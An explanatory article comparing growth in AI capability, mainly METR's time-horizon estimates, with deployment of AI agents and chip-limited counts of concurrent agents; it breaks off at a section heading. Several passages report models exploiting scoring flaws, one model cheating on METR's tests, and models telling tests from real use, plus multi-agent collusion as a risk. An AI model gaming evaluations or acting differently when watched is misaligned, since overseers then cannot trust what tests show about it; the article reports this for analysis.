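# Comparing growth rates of AI capability and the deployment of AI agents

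## What is being compared and why it matters

AI capability is what AI models can do. The deployment of AI agents is how much of that ability people and firms use. Both have grown quickly in the 2020s, but one can grow without the other. A model may pass a demanding test long before any firm trusts it with the same job, and a mediocre model may reach millions of users. Their relative growth affects forecasts of AI's economic impact, the demand for computer chips, and which safety problems arise first. People who compare the two often disagree about which is growing faster, partly because there is little data and partly because they use the same words for different quantities.

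### Agents, capability and deployment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with limited human direction. Asked for a table for four on Friday, a chatbot would list restaurants, while an agent would check the diners' calendars, try booking pages until it found a free table, reserve it and send out the invitations. Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude AI models, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), lists restaurant reservations among the small, well-defined jobs that agents already do with little autonomy. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives the more ambitious example of an agent that carries out a whole literature review from one broad question, finding, filtering and summarising the papers.

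There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for systems that work with little or no human oversight, while Anthropic includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes scoring systems on dimensions such as autonomy and the complexity of their goals, instead of sorting them into agents and non-agents.

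The choice of definition affects what gets counted. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex and 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT used an outside tool. A count based on tool use alone would therefore include about a fifth of ChatGPT exchanges and miss about two fifths of Codex exchanges.

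Capability here means what a model can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Deployment means the use of agents for real work, which can be measured by the number of agents, the share of firms using them or the amount of work done. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then becomes part of products and workflows, and finally changes society measurably. Long delays can separate these stages. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that such delays will recur, because software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

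### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows at a constant rate when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double, and the factor by which it grows in a year follows from that:

yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

A quantity that doubles every twelve months grows by a factor of 2 in a year. The factor is 4 if it doubles every six months and 16 if it doubles every three. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so modest disagreements about doubling times lead to large disagreements about where things will stand in a few years.

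Johnston and colleagues report that weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. A fivefold increase is about 2.32 doublings in five months, or one every 2.15 months. Putting 2.15 into the formula gives a yearly factor of about 48. This restates five months of growth in yearly terms and is not a forecast, because a product growing at that rate would soon run out of new users. The high growth rate also reflects a low starting point, and it coincided with a very small share of users. Among individual account holders active on ChatGPT or Codex, fewer than 1% had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

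### Three ways for capability to outrun deployment

The claim that capability is outrunning deployment can mean that capability is growing at a faster rate, that the absolute gap between the two is widening, or that the adoption lag is getting longer. The adoption lag is the time between a capability becoming available and coming into use.

To put all three on one scale, let capability be the number of kinds of office task that agents can do, and deployment the number of kinds that firms actually give them. The lag is the number of years since capability was at deployment's current level. The numbers below are invented. In case A, capability is at 80 in year 4 and deployment reaches 80 in year 6, so the lag is two years.

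| Case | Capability, years 1 to 6 | Deployment, year 4 → year 6 | Growth from year 4 to year 6 | Gap, year 4 → year 6 | Lag, year 4 → year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 | 10 → 80 | capability ×4, deployment ×8 | 70 → 240 | 3 years → 2 years |
| B | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600 | 100 → 200 | capability ×1.5, deployment ×2 | 300 → 400 | 3 years → 4 years |
| C | 100, 110, 130, 170, 340, 680 | 100 → 170 | capability ×4, deployment ×1.7 | 70 → 510 | 3 years → 2 years |

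In case A, deployment grows faster than capability and the lag shrinks, but the gap more than triples, because multiplying a small number by eight can add less than multiplying a large one by four. If both rates held, the gap would still be widening in year 8 but would be gone by year 10. In case B, deployment also grows faster, but firms take longer and longer to catch up with what agents could already do. In case C, capability suddenly accelerates and now grows much faster than deployment. The lag still shortens, because firms are still working through the tasks that agents mastered when capability was growing slowly.

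If capability is above deployment and grows at a higher rate, the gap between them widens. But a widening gap does not imply that capability has the higher growth rate, as cases A and B show, so on its own it is weak evidence about which is growing faster. Growth rates, gaps and lags also require different data. Measuring capability's growth rate requires a scale on which "twice as capable" means something, and no true scale of that kind exists. Measuring a gap requires capability and deployment to be in the same unit. Measuring a lag requires only two recorded dates for each task.

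A comparison at a single date can't show whether capability is growing faster than deployment. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Tests by the evaluator METR indicated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median uninterrupted stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran past roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions that METR's figure measures how long a person would need, while the Claude Code figures measure how long the agent ran. Even if they measured the same thing, the figures would show only that a gap existed in early 2026.

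### Three numbers of agents

"The number of agents" is just as ambiguous. It can mean how many agents people have set up, how many are running at the same time (concurrent agents) or, loosely, how much work agents do.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how much a count of agents created can mislead. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed the site for just over eight months. The site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but only about 185,000 of them (12%) ever posted or commented. The number active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%, so someone tracking registrations would have reported rapid growth while activity was falling. The security firm Wiz traced the registered accounts to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and found that the site had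 no way to check whether an account belonged to an autonomous agent.

Concurrent agents are harder to count than registrations, but their number is a better measure of agent activity. Unlike registrations, it is also limited by the world's stock of chips. The number of users is a poor substitute because it counts everyone equally, however many agents they run. Johnston and colleagues found that about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once in the week they examined. Inside the company, 28.6% of users had five or more running at once at some point. The median OpenAI employee ran agents for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, equivalent to a tenth of an agent running around the clock. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 agent-hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

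The amount of work agents do can grow even when the number of users barely changes. Almost every OpenAI employee already uses Codex, so the number of users there can hardly grow. Yet between November 2025 and June 2026, the median employee's monthly output across Codex and ChatGPT, measured in tokens (units of text averaging about three quarters of a word), rose 13-fold in legal roles and more than 50-fold among researchers. Tokens are a rough measure of work, since a verbose agent produces more of them for the same result. Even so, Johnston and colleagues conclude that counts of active users may become less informative as agents spread, and they suggest also tracking running time, concurrency and the difficulty of delegated tasks.

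### Why the answer matters for safety

If deployment grows faster than capability, there will be many agents of moderate ability, and many of the problems will come from their numbers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts multi-agent failures into miscoordination (agents share a goal but their actions interfere with one another), conflict (their goals differ and they miss outcomes that would be better for everyone) and collusion (they cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market).

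One experiment paired two language models as drivers who had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each convention works among drivers who share it, so testing either model only with models trained on the same convention would have missed the problem.

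Having many agents also gives less protection against mistakes than it seems to. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a handful of similar ones, with the same blind spots and security holes. Unlike a thousand human clerks, who make different mistakes, a thousand copies of one model may make the same mistake on the same day.

Oversight also gets harder. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, probably in part because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) reports that in surveys by the software vendor Optro, only a quarter of respondents had a comprehensive view of their employees' use of AI. It is much less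 clear how often such failures happen in practice. The driving experiment shows how they can happen, but not how often, and it used small samples and models that are now old. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled to be irreversible.

If capability grows faster than deployment, the worry is that a few very capable systems will exist, perhaps only inside the companies that built them, and that the rest of society will have little experience of them when their effects arrive. Sarma and colleagues point out that a developer may hold a system back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons, and that dangerous capabilities can have consequences before they are widely used. For example, one person can carry out a cyberattack with one capable system.

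Regulators, insurers and the public learn much of what they know about a technology after its release, through incident reports, monitoring and everyday use. When a technology is little deployed, they learn little this way and must rely more on tests before release. Those tests have become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench useless rules and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. They also find little evidence on which measures improve a society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. Spending on this question is small. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems came to at most £4 million,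 compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024.

However, systems that few people use can harm only a few people through everyday error, and a developer can watch a handful of systems more closely than anyone can watch millions. How reassuring this is depends on whether the feared effect requires wide use. Job losses do, so Sarma and colleagues think labour and education policy can follow observed economic change, while safety and security measures should respond to capability as it appears.

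Even if few AI agents are in use, that may soon change. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can easily duplicate a trained system and spread the cost of training over millions of copies. A capability in one laboratory can therefore spread to many agents as fast as chip supply, prices and customer demand allow.

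## METR's time horizons: how fast capability grows

The best-known estimates of how fast AI capability grows come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizons of the best models have grown by a factor of 3 to 17 a year, depending on which years and tasks are included. Researchers disagree about whether capability itself grows at that rate and whether the rate will last.

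### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were small jobs from everyday software work. The longest included research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. The tasks were self-contained, and a program could check the results.

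METR starts by paying people to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of its results, describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They work as fast as they can, generally from the same instructions as the models. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. When it has no reliable human time, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

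Each model then attempts every task six times, inside software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them where necessary. METR fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than horizons at 50%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour task.

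The last step is to plot the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do half of everything a person does in two hours. On tasks of about that length, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR timed people who were new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the project might need far less. Horizons also vary between fields. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen.

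### From seven months to under four

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised its tasks and re-estimated 14 models under the name Time Horizon 1.1. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

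| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | ×3.3 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | ×7 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | ×17 |
| November 2026 report | about 3.6 months | ×10 |

Three years of growth at the first rate would multiply horizons by about 35, and three years at the last rate by about 1,000.

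The doubling time fell from seven months to 131 days for two reasons. One is that the newer figure leaves out the slower years before 2023. In its announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, METR calculated that the doubling time since 2023 was already 165 days on the old tasks. The other reason is the new tasks, which made the trend line steeper by lowering the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days with either set of tasks, which METR rounds to seven months.

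The November figure is not evidence that growth accelerated further during 2026, because its doubling time of about 110 days is longer than the 89 days METR had already found for models since 2024. A rough comparison suggests that "ten times a year" may be somewhat high. The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and 20 months later Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours. That is a doubling every 4.2 months, or a factor of about seven a year. The comparison is rough because the later tasks were new and harder.

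### Error margins and the shortage of hard tasks

The 95% confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, or growth by a factor of 4.8 to 10.6 per year. Estimates for single models are less certain. Time Horizon 1.1 puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

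The margins are wide because METR has run short of hard tasks. The curve's halfway point depends on tasks that a model sometimes fails, and the best models fail few of METR's tasks. When only a handful of long tasks remain, the result on one or two of them can move the estimate by hours. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR could therefore say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It could give no robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tests. The November report added much longer tasks.

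The estimated growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. The task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so a twofold error in one horizon barely changes the slope of the trend line. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting the failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

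An error that grew with task length would affect the growth estimate more. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the true growth would be faster than the estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Kwa reports a colleague's related concern that most of the long tasks have only estimated lengths, so a consistent error in those estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

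### Do other measures agree?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The best model's score has been rising by about 14 points a year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or a factor of seven, which matches Time Horizon 1.1. The match is only limited confirmation, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already measured.

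Epoch AI also looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, because a computer can check the answers. Progress may be slower where success is harder to check. METR's November report included some such tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

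Two groups have measured time horizons in cybersecurity. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from 8 months the previous November, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At these rates, horizons grow about sixfold and fourfold a year, respectively. Lyptus also found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model could use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, so a horizon depends partly on how much the tester is willing to spend.

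The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work, measuring how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast on this index, which does not depend on METR's tasks or its way of timing people.

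Data from OpenAI suggest that growth on real research tasks has been somewhat slower than on METR's tests, though still fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's curve through each month's pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of a little under one hour in March and a little over two in October. That is a doubling about every five months, or a factor of five a year. The calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each month.

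The results are worse at higher reliability. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolating from benchmarks would give figures 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Agents can improve a great deal on long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

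### The record of pretraining loss

A very different measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any training to follow instructions or act as an agent. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of its models on a fixed set of text they had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8.

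Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Capability is not necessarily growing seven times as fast, because the loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has shown that this can make a large difference, with figures reported in IT之家's Chinese news article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902), but they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

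The sudden change of slope may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and computing power could have taken effect within a few months. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

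Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own similar index shows a matching break in 2026. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could keep an improvement in pretraining from showing up in the benchmarks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on their note, stresses that this is a hypothesis.

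### Is ten times the task length ten times the capability?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even if time horizons grow tenfold a year, it would be wrong to say that AI capability does, because capability has no scale like Celsius, on which one degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, because a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

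The Remote Labor Index shows how much the apparent growth of capability depends on the measure. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best agent's share of successful projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, a factor of 16.5. Its share of failures fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, a factor of 1.7, and its odds of success rose by a factor of 27. All three factors describe the same projects, and the data don't establish which one measures the growth of capability.

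Time horizons look safer because minutes are a proper scale, on which ten hours is ten times one hour. But it is hard to get from hours to capability. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 693. Task length has grown tenfold, while accuracy on each step has risen by less than one percentage point and the error rate has fallen by 90%. The example is too simple, because real agents can notice and correct mistakes, but it shows how modest improvements can greatly increase task length. A finite amount of improvement could even produce an infinite horizon, if it made the model always able to recover from its mistakes. Kwa sees a good argument that an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite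 horizon.

In METR's January 2026 defence of its measure, which predates Lewis's essay, Kwa describes the time horizon as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people. He considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than any model's exact horizon, and thinks the data are good enough to estimate that slope. He does not claim that the slope measures capability in general. He also warns that doubling the horizon does not double how much work can be automated, partly because some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

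METR's claim and Lewis's argument are compatible. METR can say that the length of software task the best models complete half the time has been growing by a factor of seven to ten each year, which is a claim with a clear unit that other groups can check. Lewis's argument rules out comparing that factor with the growth in the number of agents to decide which is growing faster. If capability were measured by the logarithm of the horizon, which is no less reasonable, the same data would show linear rather than exponential growth.

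His argument weakens estimates of the adoption lag much less, because those estimates need only dates. METR's data provide half of what is needed by showing roughly when models could first do one-hour tasks and when they could first do eight-hour tasks.

### Exponential growth or successive S-curves?

An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, slows after an inflection point and then levels off at a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that this pattern fits METR's data about as well as exponential growth does. The paper was written in February 2026 and uses 15 leading models released up to November 2025, so later models provide a test.

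Their simplest version is a single S-curve with its inflection on 6 June 2025. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes for two models released around then, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection, so the ceiling would be near three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that at 320 minutes, although its error margin was wide enough to leave doubt. The entire interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, lies above the ceiling, so the single S-curve no longer fits.

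This is partly because Ge and colleagues fitted the curve by minimising errors in minutes, so the latest few models, which have the longest horizons, largely determined its shape. METR fits its line to logarithms, which gives a doubling in 2020 as much weight as a doubling in 2025. METR also warns that when growth has not yet visibly slowed, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of the two fits is unfair and say they want to show how fragile forecasts are rather than offer a firm one of their own.

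Their more interesting version has two S-curves multiplied together:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without working through a problem step by step, and "reasoning" is what it gains from being trained to do so. OpenAI introduced this training with its o1 model in September 2024. The fitted inflection point is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. As one technology's growth slows, the next one's speeds up, and the product of the two can look exponential until the last one levels off.

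Ge and colleagues prove a simplified form of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves multiplied together. The product grows exponentially at first, more slowly as each curve passes its inflection, and hardly at all after the last one. Its percentage growth rate can only fall, so doubling times should get longer, but METR's have become shorter. The fitted model can allow for that because its "1 +" lets a new technology add to an existing base and temporarily speed up growth.

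Its S-curve forecast, meant to challenge METR's original exponential trend, stays close to that trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. Nothing published since shows horizons levelling off. If horizons had doubled every seven months, they would have grown from the 173 minutes METR measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 to about six hours by July 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had passed that by May, and the best models in the November report reached 27 hours, so horizons have grown faster than both the S-curve forecast and the exponential trend.

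The broader idea of successive S-curves has held up better than the forecast. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of the gains came from reasoning. Ge and colleagues inferred a similar history from METR's data alone. But they expected base ability to stay on its plateau, and pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. This also fits the idea, since large-scale reasoning training may have reached Anthropic later. If so, the second speed-up needs no special explanation, such as AI's current help with AI research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)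 examines. Each company would also speed up this way only once, and the pace at the frontier would not keep rising as the others caught up.

Successive S-curves and steady exponential growth give the same forecast as long as new techniques keep arriving. The forecasts differ only when a technique stops producing gains and nothing replaces it, and past time horizons cannot be used to predict when that will happen. Ge and colleagues accept that curve fitting cannot determine whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, and they leave that question to people who know the technology.

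## Epoch AI's estimates of how many agents the world's chips can run

METR's time horizons describe what one agent can do, while the world's stock of AI chips limits how many agents can run at once. Epoch AI estimated how many agents OpenAI's chips could run in October 2025, and how many the world's chips could run a year later. For a model of fixed size, the limit has been rising by a factor of three to five a year. For a fixed level of ability, it rises much faster, because reaching that level takes less and less compute.

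### Seven million digital workers at OpenAI

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks its models could already do. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The first was based on hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for inference (running trained models), enough for roughly 10^25 operations a day at realistic efficiency. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for software that calls the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the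 two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

The human side of the division is harder, and the two methods Epoch AI tried gave very different answers.

| Method | Tokens in a person's working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on METR's tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

The first method assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens, and that a GPT-5 token is worth the same as a token of human thought. The second method replaces that equivalence with the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for a software task that takes a person an hour. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which is 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour working day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses only about 30,000 tokens in an hour, so GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many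 tokens as the person on these tasks. That ratio accounts for the whole difference between the two rows.

The ratio also varies with the kind of work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. Epoch AI therefore combined the methods and arrived at a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

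The estimate of seven million digital workers covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, and Epoch AI says the models could not fully substitute for people, so the figure does not equal seven million jobs. OpenAI was also already using those 19 trillion tokens, mostly to answer questions in ChatGPT, and would have had to shut down ChatGPT to run seven million digital workers. The estimate soon became outdated, because it assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in total, and Epoch AI later put the figure for the end of 2025 at 1.7 million.

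### From memory chips to agents

The 2026 estimate covers the whole world and starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI chips need HBM, which consists of stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the processor. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the supply by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Forecasts of HBM shipments can therefore be used to estimate how many AI chips the industry can make.

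Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe the calculation:

concurrent agents = number of chips the memory allows × agents per chip

Epoch AI used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 2025 through 2027 and expressed the result in equivalents of the GB300, a recent Nvidia chip. It defined an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex.

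The second term also depends on memory. To produce each token, a chip must read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a record of the conversation so far, known as the KV cache. All the sessions on a group of chips share one copy of the weights, but each session needs its own cache, which grows with the length of its context. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. The weights take up 500 gigabytes. The cache takes up about 0.28 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,500 tokens, so a session with 128,000 tokens of context needs about 4.2 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips, the predecessor of the GB300, has 13.4 terabytes of memory. Once the weights are loaded, the rack has room for about 46,000 of the shorter sessions but only about 3,000 of the longer ones.

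Requiring a minimum speed lowers these numbers further, because the chips have to read every session's cache again for each new token, and processing a long input takes disproportionately more computation than a short one. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second Nvidia's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could produce at the end of 2025 if each user gets at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing its totals by 35 gives the largest number of sessions those chips could run at once.

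| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Sessions at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts the number of sessions by a factor of 40. Any estimate of the number of agents therefore depends heavily on context length, and agents tend to have long contexts because they keep adding files, search results and their own earlier steps. However, the table somewhat underestimates how many agents the chips can run, because Epoch AI assumed that the chips process the entire input from scratch for every request. Agents mostly reread text that the chips have already processed. This text made up more than 85% of agents' tokens on the platform OpenRouter, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached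 prompts explode*. Keeping the processed text saves computation but still takes up memory.

A serving benchmark can measure the number of agents per chip directly. In the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, for example, Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions on a system to find the largest number of agents it can sustain at a set speed. Requests average about 27,000 tokens, according to NVIDIA. Outside testers can run this kind of test on an open model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only Anthropic and OpenAI can run it on their own best models.

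Costs offer a way around this problem. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a catalogue of its research, lists the cost of an agent-hour as an input to the estimate, along with HBM supply and serving benchmarks. Presumably this is because the cost can be used to work out how much of a chip an agent uses. To take invented prices, suppose an hour on a chip costs $6 and an hour of an agent's running time costs its provider 50 cents. The chip must then be running about 12 agents. If the agent's hour costs $2, the chip is running three. The method's weakness is that outsiders can see what companies charge but have to guess their profit margins, and an error in that guess changes the estimated number of agents in proportion.

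Li and Bye estimate that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million concurrent agents on frontier models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also convert these numbers into working hours. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours each. The frontier agents would therefore match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time workers, and the DeepSeek agents those of 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Equal hours don't imply equal output, however, because an agent may work much faster than a person or spend hours on a mistake.

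The 2025 estimate of 7 million and the 2026 estimate of 33 to 171 million can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The 2025 estimate is for a single company and counts eight-hour working days. The 2026 estimate is for the whole world, counts sessions that run continuously, and includes chips not yet made.

### How fast the ceiling is rising

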